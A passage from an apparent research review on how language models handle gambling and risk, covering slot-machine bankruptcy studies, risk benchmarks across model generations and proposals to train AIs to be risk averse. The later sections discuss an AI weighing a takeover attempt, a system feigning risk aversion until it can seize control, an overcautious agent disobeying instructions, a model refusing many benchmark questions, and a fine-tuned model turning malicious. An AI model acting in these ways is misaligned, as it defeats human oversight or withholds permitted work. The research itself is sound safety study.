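| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $18 | 27.5 | $61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $11 | 7.6 | $99 |
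| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $24 | 7.7 | $88 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets than when its bets were fixed. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a model betting $10 a spin can't lose $100 in fewer than ten spins, and with fixed bets the models played an average of only two to nine spins.

The models also went broke in different ways. Gemini went bankrupt on its first bet in 320 games, which make up about two fifths of its bankruptcies. An all-in bet loses 70% of the time, which suggests that Gemini opened with one in roughly 460 of its 1,600 games. Claude made small bets for a long time and staked a total of $483 per game, nearly five times its starting money. With an average loss of ten cents per dollar bet, it would be expected to lose about $48 per game, close to the $52 it did lose.

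### Choosing again after a loss

To check whether larger bets explained the difference, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum. One group had to stake the maximum on every spin, while the other could stake any amount up to it. They tested three models with all five prompt additions and maximums of $10, $30, $50 and $70. The group that chose its bets still went bankrupt more often, by an average of 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

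This happened partly because models refused large fixed bets. GPT-4o-mini placed a $70 bet in only 36% of games and never bet again after losing. The comparison is cleaner for Gemini, which played every game under both rules. With a $70 maximum, it went bankrupt in 20% of games when bets were fixed and 62% when it chose them, even though the bets it chose were smaller. It also played about twice as many spins when it could choose.

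A further experiment with LLaMA added one freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Spins per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game sets the bet at $70 | 2% | $68 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | $37 | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model picks each bet, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model picks each bet, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 100% | 15.1 |

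LLaMA's bankruptcy rate rose sharply only when it could choose a new bet after each result. Its bets were then smaller on average than under either fixed-bet rule, so it went bankrupt because it kept playing. Lee and colleagues conclude that variable betting leads to bankruptcy because it lets the model choose a new bet after a loss.

The experiment doesn't fully explain why this choice matters. After losing a fixed $70 bet, LLaMA had $30 left and had to bet all of it to keep playing. A model that could choose its bet could risk $5 instead, which may have made continuing seem cheap. But small bets can't be the full explanation, because LLaMA went bankrupt in at most 15% of games at any of the four fixed stakes tested. Researchers could separate the effect of bet size from the effect of choosing by making one copy of the model place the same sequence of bets that another copy chose.

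### Why a target favours bold bets

A target can make large bets sensible even when every bet loses money on average. Suppose a player wants to turn $100 into $300 and will stop only on reaching $300 or going broke. Each dollar staked costs ten cents on average, so if S is the average total staked, the chance of success is approximately

(100 − 0.1 × S) / 300.

The player should therefore reach the target while staking as little as possible in total. Small bets do the opposite, because the player stakes the same money again and again:

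| Bet on each spin | Chance of reaching $300 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1.4% | $960 |
| $10 | 8.4% | $740 |
| $20 | 17.6% | $460 |
| $50 | 25.2% | $210 |
| $100 | 30.0% | $100 |

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that in a losing game, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching a target than "bold play", which means staking everything or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, notes that this result covers other payouts as well as even-money bets. A machine that pays three times the stake breaks even at a one-in-three chance of winning, so at 30% it is a losing game and the result applies. Schweinsberg also showed that under some limits on the size of even-money bets, it is sometimes better to bet slightly less than bold play requires.

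In a favourable game the advice reverses, and small bets are better. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) gives the example of a player who wants to double $100 by betting on a coin that wins 60% of the time. Betting everything at once succeeds 60% of the time, while repeated $1 bets are practically certain to reach $200 eventually.

An agent trained on a reward of 1 for finishing with at least $300 and 0 otherwise would thus have reason to bet everything on the slot machine but make only very small bets on the favourable coin. Its attitude to risk would also depend on its balance. Below $300 it would accept bad odds, and at $300 it would refuse even a very good bet if losing would take it below the target.

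Bold play can look like loss chasing. If the target is $160, a bold player with $100 stakes $30, because a win adds twice the stake. After a loss, the player has $70 and stakes $45, and after another loss, stakes the remaining $25. The second bet is larger in dollars, and each bet is a larger share of the balance than the one before. This player reaches $160 about 57% of the time and otherwise goes broke. An observer who saw only the rising bets might call the player reckless, but no other strategy has a better chance of reaching $160.

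### What happened when models set targets

Lee and colleagues tested targets most directly in another game. Each round, a model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles. In the version for the two open-weight models (LLaMA and Gemma), the gambles paid 1.8 times the stake with a 50% chance, 3.6 times with a 25% chance, or 9 times with a 10% chance. All three lose 10% of the stake on average, so expected profit can't explain a preference among them.

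When the prompt told models to set their own target, they went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% without that instruction. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 16% to 50%, while Gemma's stayed at about 11%. An instruction to maximize reward had no separate effect in this game. At the slot machine, however, each instruction raised LLaMA's and Gemma's bets by about five percentage points of their balance.

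The models also chose the riskiest gamble more often when they had targets, in 38% to 42% of decisions, compared with 26% to 32% without them. The exact shares are uncertain because many GPT replies reached their length limit before stating a final decision. A player following bold play would make the same shift. With $10 bets and no limit on rounds, a player who wants to turn $100 into $150 succeeds about 53% of the time with the riskiest gamble, but only about a quarter of the time with the safest one. With the riskiest gamble, a single large win can reach the target before the player has staked much money.

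A target could also explain Gemini's all-in opening bets, at least in the games whose prompts asked for one. It doesn't explain long runs of small bets, which are close to the worst way to reach a distant target in a losing game. It also doesn't fit Claude's results at the slot machine. A player who stops only at a target or at zero would either go bankrupt or leave with at least $100, but Claude left with $61 on average in the games where it avoided bankruptcy. Models also went bankrupt when they weren't told to set a target.

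The theory also doesn't explain how the models chose their targets. The prompt let them pick any amount, so they could have set a target of $100 and stopped immediately. In one game, Claude's balance had fallen to $66 when it wrote, "I want to reach at least $100 by the end of the game." Its earlier loss had left it below that target, which gave it a reason to keep betting.

Models also raised their targets during play, which is even harder to defend. They did so in 48% to 50% of games with the target instruction and 11% to 17% without it. If only targets that the models stated outright are counted, the rates were 25% to 37% with the instruction and almost zero without it. All four models available only through an API were also more likely to raise a target they had already reached when given the instruction.

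Bold play makes sense because a player who succeeds can stop. Suppose a player reaches $300 with one all-in bet, then raises the target to $900 and then to $2,700, betting everything each time. The chance of success falls from 30% to 9% to 2.7%, and the average balance falls from $90 to $81 to $73. If the player always raises the target, ruin is certain. A target that rises on a known schedule is different, because the player can plan for it. Chen et al. report in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* that, for even-money bets, bold play remains best against a target that rises with inflation.

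### Did the models chase their losses?

Loss chasing means betting more to win back lost money. Lee and colleagues measured each bet as a share of the balance. After one loss, this share rose by an average of 58% when models chose their bets and 10% when bets were fixed.

This measure exaggerates the behaviour. A model that bets $30 out of $100, loses and bets $30 again has raised the share of its balance that it bets from 30% to 43%, a relative increase of 43%. The measure also counts every decrease as zero, so random variation looks like an increase. A model that picked $10 or $20 at random on each spin would show an average rise of 25% even if its balance never changed. Lee and colleagues found a rise of 28% after wins. They acknowledge the effect of a shrinking balance and use the measure to track risk after a loss, not deliberately larger bets.

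The models' written reasoning offers some support. Five of the six more often mentioned recovering losses when they could choose their bets. However, the researchers counted keywords, a method that doesn't distinguish plans to recover losses from warnings against trying. One GPT-4.1-mini response listed as an example of loss recovery cautions against raising bets to win money back faster.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" for a pattern of behaviour that resembles what the clinical criteria for pathological gambling describe. They don't claim that a model feels craving or withdrawal, or that it suffers.

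Other research suggests that models don't react to losses as people do. People tend to take more risk while a loss is still open, but less once they have paid it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, asked 25 language models for wagers after both kinds of loss. Large open losses raised the wagers, as they do in people, but small ones lowered them. Larger settled losses also led to larger wagers, the opposite of the human pattern. The study pooled single answers to described situations across models, so a particular model might still chase losses during a long game.

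Lee and colleagues also compared the internal activity of LLaMA and Gemma before unusually large and unusually small bets, then removed the difference while the models played. Gemma's average bet fell from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. This method can change how much the models bet, but it doesn't show why they made those bets.

### Instructions and stated odds

The models may have made some of their bets because they didn't know the odds. Only some prompts gave both the payout and the chance of winning. *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1974) showed that a gambler with a target can play almost perfectly without knowing the chance of winning. But a model with $100 can't learn much about this machine by playing it, because telling a 30% chance of winning from the break-even chance of 33.3% with reasonable confidence would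 take about 750 spins.

Stating the odds reduced bankruptcies only modestly. Among prompts with three additions, models that chose their bets went bankrupt in 28% of games when the prompt gave both numbers and 36% otherwise. These figures combine the four models in that analysis.

Lee and colleagues helped the models much more by adding an instruction explaining that the game loses money on average and that quitting immediately maximizes expected value. When the models could choose bets of up to $70, the instruction cut Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to 0% and LLaMA's from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the instruction. Because the instruction stated the answer, the improvement doesn't show that the models could work it out themselves when asked to maximize expected value.

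A description of the player can have a similarly large effect. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person for up to 50 rounds. The rich character played 1.1 rounds on average and the poor one 37.4. Dubedy links this to prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and often take risks to avoid a loss. But the prompt told the rich character to preserve wealth and the poor one to take calculated risks, so the model may have been following instructions. Testing the effect of wealth would require giving every character the same goal.

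### Evidence from newer models

The six models in the slot-machine study were small or old by late 2026, and no one appears to have published a direct replication on current ones. The closest evidence is from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), in which models made single choices between a gamble and a sure amount. When the gamble was worth less on average, GPT-4o-mini still took it 54% of the time, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 took it at most 10% of the time. The newer models might therefore quit the slot machine sooner, but single choices don't show what they would do after several losses if they still hadn't reached a target.

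## How risk attitudes have changed across generations of language models

Researchers can compare many models by giving each the same single choice between a gamble and a sure amount. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) did this for the research organization Rethink Priorities in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They didn't train the models on the outcomes, so the results describe the risk attitudes that models bring to a financial task from their general training.

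### Pricing a gamble in tokens

In the basic test, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens and asked each question 50 times. They fitted a curve to the share of answers that took the sure amount. The sure amount at which this curve crosses 50% is the model's certainty equivalent.

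The crossing point, the sure amount at which a model stops gambling, was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure counts as risk neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a model that gambles when offered 9 and takes the sure amount when offered 10 has a crossing point of about 9.5. OpenAI's smaller models moved toward neutrality less steadily. The "nano" version fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of neutrality.

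*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and found that later ones gambled more, even though their estimated risk aversion did not change significantly. The later models also weighted losses less heavily relative to gains and chose less randomly.

### Calculating the average and acting on it

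Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models look risk neutral because they more often calculate expected values and choose the option with the higher one. In early GPT models, the certainty equivalent was closer to neutral when the prompt showed all the sure amounts together or asked for reasoning before the answer, both of which make the calculation easier. A calculation also gives the same result however the question is worded, which would explain why newer models' answers vary less with wording.

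The researchers tested this interpretation on seven model families by having two other language models classify the written reasoning. The share of replies that stated an expected value rose from 54% for GPT-4o to 94% for GPT-5.6. In most other families, the older models already calculated expected value, usually correctly, but then gave more weight to details of the scenario. Newer models more often ignored the scenario. Among GPT replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% to 93%. Outside the GPT family, the main change was therefore in how much weight models gave the calculation, although written reasoning may not reveal how a model decides.

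Claude Opus 5 is the main exception among the leading models. It valued the gamble at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a person, while GPT-5.6 gave the same answer for everyone. The gap was larger for Kimi K3, at 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person. An agent that manages someone else's money may therefore be more cautious than a test of its own preferences suggests.

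Opus 5 was also less consistent. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately changed its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens, but did not change those of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

### Ten dollars and ten million

The researchers then raised the stakes, using gambles with average payouts from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average. The table shows roughly how much of the average each model would give up for certainty. The last column gives the relative risk aversion that would explain each model's choice at $10 million if the recipient had no other money.

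| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million | Implied relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0.6 |

The prompt included the gamble's expected value, so poor arithmetic can't explain this caution. Growing more cautious as the stakes rise makes sense for someone with ordinary savings, to whom $10 million matters far more than $10. But the prompt didn't include the recipient's wealth, and the same caution would be excessive for a large fund. A fund with $1 billion that maximized log wealth would give up only about $12,000 to avoid the $10 million gamble, while Sonnet 5 would give up $2.4 million.

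An investor who tests a model on a small account could misjudge how it would manage a large portfolio. A model that looks risk neutral with $1,000 may turn down profitable risks with $10 million, even when they involve only a small share of the portfolio. An investor who wants a cautious agent could therefore reject a model that would have been careful with larger sums. An agent with constant relative risk aversion would avoid this problem, because it stakes the same share of any account on the same bet.

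Two smaller open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake, but this may not hold for other prompts. In another of the benchmark's tests, Llama valued a 50% chance of $400 at only about $123, and Qwen chose every sure amount it was offered over a gamble of that kind. Both models may have stayed close to neutral in the stakes test by relying on the expected value that the prompt gave them.

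*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) reports the same problem with small sums. When asked for advice on gambles with a $10 prize, models often treated the question as a maths problem and chose the option with the higher average payoff. Differences between models appeared only when prizes were at least $1,000.

At high stakes, Claude Opus 5 recommended a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, while Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble, which is worth $100,000 on average. Claude pointed out that nobody could repeat the gamble often enough to get the average payout. The sure $30,000 is also the right choice for anyone who maximizes log wealth and has less than about $1.4 million.

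### Mathematics, human text or safety training

The best evidence on what caused these changes comes from comparing models that share a starting point. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models many versions of three pairs of gambles. Among the leading models, the choices of reasoning models had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a risk-neutral agent, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models. Reordering the options or describing gains as losses changed the conversational models' choices much more than the reasoning models'.

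The same split appeared between reasoning and conversational versions of the open-weight Qwen and Olmo models, so Ge and colleagues consider training in mathematical reasoning a key cause. For Olmo 3, they also examined versions saved after each stage of training and found that neither preference optimization nor reinforcement learning had a systematic effect. They suggest that the difference arises earlier, when the model learns to imitate example answers.

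This comparison can't fully separate the effects of mathematical knowledge and the habit of working through a problem before answering. But the GPT models in the generational test ran without extended reasoning mode, so longer thinking at the time of the choice can't explain that trend.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) seems to contradict the mathematical explanation. Wang and colleagues fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices of six small models. The best fit predicted 94% of choices by a conversational Llama model but only 74% by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematics. Ge and colleagues had found a mathematical version of the same model almost perfectly predictable.

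The choice of gambles could explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues included pairs with equal average payoffs, where a risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either option. If half the pairs were ties and the model chose at random in those cases, even the correct utility function would predict only about 75% of its choices. But this can't explain the result for a reasoning model based on Llama, where the best-fitting utility function predicted only 60% of choices.

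Mathematical training might explain the move toward neutrality, but not why caution grows with the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up this pattern from text by and about people, who also become more cautious when more money is at stake. Alternatively, safety training may have taught them to be careful when a decision has serious consequences. Both explanations predict the same result, and the benchmark has no pair of models that differ only in their safety training. The Olmo comparison doesn't settle the question either, because preference optimization can reward many qualities besides caution, and nobody tested those versions at different stakes. (Training aimed specifically at risk aversion is another matter.)

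Some results count against the idea that safety training makes models cautious in general. Fish and colleagues found that most Claude models were cautious about large gambles but fairly willing to take risks in a personality survey that asked about activities such as whitewater rafting. Anthropic makes both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, yet Opus 5 was more cautious than Sonnet 5 with tokens and less cautious with dollars.

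### Does caution carry over to other tasks?

Fish and colleagues tested whether a model's answers about gambles predict the advice it gives on real dilemmas, such as whether to change careers. They started with 54 models and kept the 29 that answered competently and consistently. Survey answers predicted which models gave riskier advice, but answers about gambles did not. A certainty equivalent may therefore be a poor predictor of what a model would do outside a simple choice between sums of money.

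Other studies found more consistent risk attitudes across tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models steer a drone, assess patients and allocate investments. The researchers compared how boldly each model acted at a given level of danger, as judged by the model itself. Five models kept nearly the same order from boldest to most cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

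In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models play poker. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered about 18% to 23%. Most models played fewer hands as the compulsory bets rose from 10 to 200 chips while starting stacks stayed at 1,000, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed how many it played. A model that plays more hands may estimate that more of them are profitable, so these differences don't directly measure a taste for risk.

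These results are compatible with the Rethink Priorities benchmark, because one model can take more risk than another in several tasks even if both become more cautious when the stakes rise. But an investor can't tell from a ranking how much of an account either model would risk.

Models may also behave differently when they have to infer the odds. When Ge and colleagues replaced stated probabilities with a list of past results, the conversational models moved much further from risk neutrality. The leading reasoning models changed less, but many smaller open-weight reasoning models changed a lot. Traders usually see past prices rather than stated probabilities, so models that are risk-neutral in the token test may not be risk-neutral in markets.

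### From one gamble to a growing account

Maximizing the expected value of a single gamble is reasonable when the sum is small. A model that followed this rule while reinvesting its winnings would stake everything on each favourable bet and eventually go broke, like the agent that maximizes expected profit on the 60% coin.

The token test can't show that GPT-5.6 would bet this way. A Kelly bettor who already has W tokens values the test's gamble at

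√(W × (W + 20)) − W.

A Kelly bettor with W tokens values the gamble at 9 tokens when W is 40.5, and this value approaches 10 as W grows. A Kelly bettor with more than 40.5 tokens would therefore make the same choices as GPT-5.6, gambling when offered a sure 9 and taking the sure amount when offered 10. The prompt doesn't say how many tokens the model already has, so these choices don't show whether the model would stake everything or considers the gamble small.

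One of the benchmark's scenarios involves compound growth. A pension fund manager must choose between a sure annual return and a fund with an equal chance of returning 12% or 2% a year for a decade. The benchmark treats a sure 7% as the neutral point because it is the average of the two rates. But $1 in the fund grows to either $3.11 or $1.22, and the average of $2.16 is equivalent to a sure return of 8.0% a year. A sure return of 6.9% gives the same expected log wealth as the fund. When offered a sure 7%, an agent that maximizes expected final wealth should therefore gamble, while a Kelly investor, who maximizes expected log wealth, should take the sure return.

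GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 were all strongly risk averse in this scenario. In one published reply, GPT-5.6 accepted a sure 5.5%. If the fund is the only wealth that counts, that choice implies a relative risk aversion above 2, which is more cautious than the Kelly criterion.

The models rarely worked out the effect of compounding. Mikaelson and colleagues examined more than 13,000 replies across the benchmark's scenarios and found only 82 that used compound wealth, a geometric mean or expected log utility. In 53 of these, the model still chose the option with the higher expected value.

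Offered a choice between a sure 5% and a gamble, Opus 5 refused the gamble in one reply and took it in another. It justified taking the gamble on the grounds that it was equivalent to a sure 5.9% even with a relative risk aversion of 10. That is true for a single year, but over ten years the equivalent return is only about 2.8%, so by its own standard the model should have taken the sure 5%.

None of these tests let a model choose what share of a growing account to stake. Live trading results don't suggest that models with nearly risk-neutral scores place the largest bets. GPT-5.1 scored close to risk-neutral in the token test, but its predecessor, GPT-5, took much smaller positions than Qwen3-Max in Alpha Arena when both were prompted to maximize profit.

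## Training models to be risk averse

The risk attitudes in the Rethink Priorities benchmark were by-products of general training. Some researchers now want developers to set a model's risk attitude deliberately, for reasons that have little to do with investment returns. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk averse as protection in case they turn out to have goals their developers didn't intend.

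Suppose such a system could try to seize control of everything, and it thinks the attempt has a half chance of success and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If the system is risk neutral about resources, only an offer of more than half of everything would persuade it not to try. But if extra resources quickly lose their value to it, a modest guaranteed payment is worth more to it than the attempt. People could then pay the system to cooperate, to reveal its real goals or to do safety research.

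### A coin flip worth $38

Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which an agent with wealth w has the utility

1 − e^(−αw).

The coefficient α sets how cautious the agent is. The paper's main example and the experiments below both use 0.01 per dollar. To value a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the agent averages e^(−0.01x) over the two payouts, which gives 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684. The certainty equivalent is −100 × log(0.684), or about $38, so the agent would choose the coin flip over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39.

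This utility never rises above 1, however much the agent gains, so a 50% chance of seizing everything is worth at most 0.5. If the agent sees only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, the offer x has to satisfy

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which works out at about $394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. If the agent put the chance of payment at 90%, about $81 would be enough. But if it put the chance at 49%, no sum would be enough, so the proposal depends much more on trust than on money.

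### Why caution should not depend on wealth

Unlike a CARA agent, an agent that maximizes log wealth becomes more willing to take a given gamble as it gets richer. The table compares the two agents on the $100 coin flip and on the even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning.

| Agent's wealth | Value of the $100 flip, log wealth | Value of the $100 flip, CARA | Stake on the 60% coin, log wealth | Stake on the 60% coin, CARA |
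|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $41 | $38 | $20 | $20 |
| $1,000 | $49 | $38 | $200 | $20 |
| $1,000,000 | $50 | $38 | $200,000 | $20 |

The two agents bet almost identically at $100, where the CARA agent's relative risk aversion is 1, but at $1 million its relative risk aversion is 10,000. The same kind of exponential reward led Baumann's coin-toss agent to stake nothing, and an agent trained on it would manage a growing account poorly.

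Thornley and MacAskill see the fixed stake as an advantage because accumulating money doesn't make a system more inclined to gamble on taking over. To give up a 50% chance at $100 trillion, a log-wealth agent would want a sure payment of about $316 million if it had $1,000, and about $10 billion if it had $1 million. The CARA agent would accept $70 in either case.

CARA is also easy to train accurately, since the trainer can work out the right choice without knowing how much wealth the agent thinks it has. And it avoids the common argument against risk aversion that an agent should accept a gamble it dislikes if it can repeat the gamble many times. A CARA agent that refuses each of several independent gambles also refuses them as a package, a point that goes back to Samuelson.

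Too much caution can make an agent steal rather than cooperate. An agent with α at 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. A less cautious agent, with α at 0.01, would cooperate, but it would still turn down a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000.

The proposal applies that attitude to the agent's own resources, not to the portfolio it manages, where an investor wouldn't want it. Thornley and MacAskill compare the agent to a hedge fund trader who is cautious about personal wealth but whose bonus encourages bolder trades with the fund's money. For example, if r is the fund's profit as a share of some maximum, a bonus of −100 × log(1 − r) dollars makes the CARA agent's utility rise linearly with profit, so the agent would manage the fund as if risk neutral. It would get $69 for half the maximum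 profit and $230 for nine tenths of it.

### Objections and replies

The argument fails for a system that is nearly certain it could take over, because no promise of payment could seem more reliable. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but they expect less powerful systems to come first and think deals with those could help people align the later ones. They also consider that someone else might try to buy the agent's services, and reply that a CARA agent gives more weight to whether an offer is credible than to its size, so an untrusted outsider couldn't win it over by offering more.

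Their answer to the problem of extreme caution is less complete. An agent extremely averse to catastrophe might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of one. Paying the agent helps if it could use the money to make the catastrophe less severe. But an instruction might multiply a tiny initial risk by 1,000, and the agent would then obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure it could receive and spend the payment even after a catastrophe. They therefore advise against combining CARA with an unconstrained goal such as maximizing human welfare.

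A system with large ambitions might also pretend to be risk averse until it had a real chance to take over. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil risk aversion early in training, before a system understands its situation well enough to pretend. They cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one co-author was unsure whether the training would work reliably on superintelligent systems, and claimed only that the chances were good enough to justify trying it.

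### From $100 to astronomical sums

Developers can afford to train on small gambles, but a chance to take over would be an enormous one. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned on small gambles extends to enormous ones in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each of the largest gambles included one option with a good chance of a moderate payoff and another with a lower chance of a far bigger one.

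Before training, the model chose the safer option about 2% of the time. After it learned to imitate worked answers based on the CARA formula, it did so about 70% of the time. Replacing some of the examples with questions whose best options were tied gave about the same result. Preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers reached 52%. Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, reached 39%.

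The effect is large, but a model that takes the risky option 30% of the time is a weak safeguard. If its choices were independent, it would have a 97% chance of taking that option at least once in ten opportunities.

A model can also answer the questions with large prizes correctly without having learned the intended degree of caution, because at such sums the CARA formula mostly comes down to choosing the option with the smallest chance of a loss. In one benchmark question, an agent with $70,000 can take an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and loses everything if the gamble fails. The second option is worth far more on average, but the CARA agent takes the first because it is less likely to fail.

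### Training on a description

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) replaced the worked answers with a written description of the agent's character. The description includes the CARA formula and statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put it in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained a second copy, which did not see the description, to respond as the first would.

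Training lasted 500 steps and used 960 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid one. None was a list of gambles with stated odds. Dhoot and colleagues tried twelve versions of the description on two Qwen and two Gemma models, and repeated Zhang's training methods on all four. The table gives the share of CARA-optimal choices, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

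| Model | No extra training | Description in prompt | Character training | Worked answers | Worked answers with ties | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 85% | 54% | 69% | 52% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 86% | 39% | 19% | 16% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 87% | 86% | 66% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 88% | 91% | 47% | 89% | 13% |

All four models could follow the description when it was in the prompt, but only the Gemma models fully learned it through training. The Gemma models changed little over roughly the first two million tokens of training and improved sharply later, while the Qwen models improved early and then levelled off. The effects of Zhang's methods also varied by model. Worked answers had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B, and preference pairs had almost none on either Gemma model.

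The table somewhat overstates how well character training compares with the other methods, because it shows the best of twelve descriptions for each model but only one run of each other method. On Gemma-4-31B, the twelve results ranged from 45% to 91% depending on the wording. Descriptions written as statements about the agent ("I am risk-averse") averaged 80% on this model, compared with 57% for those written as procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control...").

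### New formats, new resources and too much caution

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format of the questions by hiding the choice inside a longer piece of work, having the model act through a software tool, replacing the numerical odds with words, or asking the model to divide a budget. Character training now did best on the Qwen models, averaging 90% and 95%, while models trained on worked answers or preference pairs scored between 46% and 57%. On the Gemma models, at least one of the other methods did better than character training.

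Oddly, Qwen3.8-27B scored 39% on the original menus and 95% on the new formats. This may be partly because the instructions differed. In the original test, models had to think briefly and return only a label, whereas in the new ones they could write out the calculation. In the budget task, the trained Qwen models typically wrote thousands of tokens before answering.

Gemma-4-31B usually answered the same task in two tokens, and it put nothing into the gamble in all 64 questions. It also refused the gamble in all 64 questions of a separate test in which a CARA agent should accept. The Qwen models accepted at least 97% of the time in that test, and Gemma-4-12B 59%. A model that always picked the safest option would also score well in the table, so Gemma-4-31B's 91% there doesn't show that it learned the right degree of caution.

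The caution carried over well to one other resource, hours of computing time, where Gemma-4-31B's share of CARA-optimal choices rose from 23% to 81%. The share didn't change when the stakes were human lives, and rose only from 21% to 26% when the money belonged to a user.

The last result may be a success, because under the description the model was supposed to be cautious with its own resources but follow the user's preferences with the user's money, and the test counted only the cautious choice as correct. When trained on worked answers with ties, the same model made the cautious choice with a user's money 81% of the time. An investor who wanted higher expected returns might prefer the model with the lower score.

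### Does the attitude spread?

Dhoot and colleagues also checked for changes in behaviour unrelated to gambles. The clearest was a greater preference for a smaller immediate reward over a larger later one. To test whether risk aversion caused this, they trained each model on a risk-seeking description and on a description of a small-town mineral museum keeper that didn't mention risk. The table gives the share of answers that favoured the immediate reward.

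| Model | No extra training | Risk averse (average of twelve) | Risk seeking | Museum keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 25% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 4% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 3% | 6% |

On the Qwen models, the museum keeper also became more impatient, so part of the increase there came from character training in general. But the risk-averse models were the most impatient in every row, and risk-seeking training made three of the four models more patient than they were before training. This may be because later rewards seem less certain. An impatient trading agent might take profits too early, but nobody has tested that.

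Risk-seeking training also had large effects on other tests, which suggests that the attitude spread, but the direction of the change is uncertain. Gemma-4-31B's published score for seeking wealth fell from 81% to 27% after it learned a description that included "There is no such thing as enough for me". The museum keeper scored 93%. Scores for seeking power followed the same unexpected pattern, so the scoring of these tests may be reversed. If so, the training made the model much more inclined to seek wealth and power.

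Other studies are more concerning. Thornley and MacAskill discuss the finding that training a model to write insecure code can also make it deceptive and malicious, perhaps because the model infers that it is playing a bad character. Training on risky financial advice can have a similar effect. One Qwen3-14B model, fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of such advice, recommended putting clients' money into speculative assets for a quick profit. When asked a question unrelated to finance, it called humans "just temporary beings" and wrote that the future belonged to AI.

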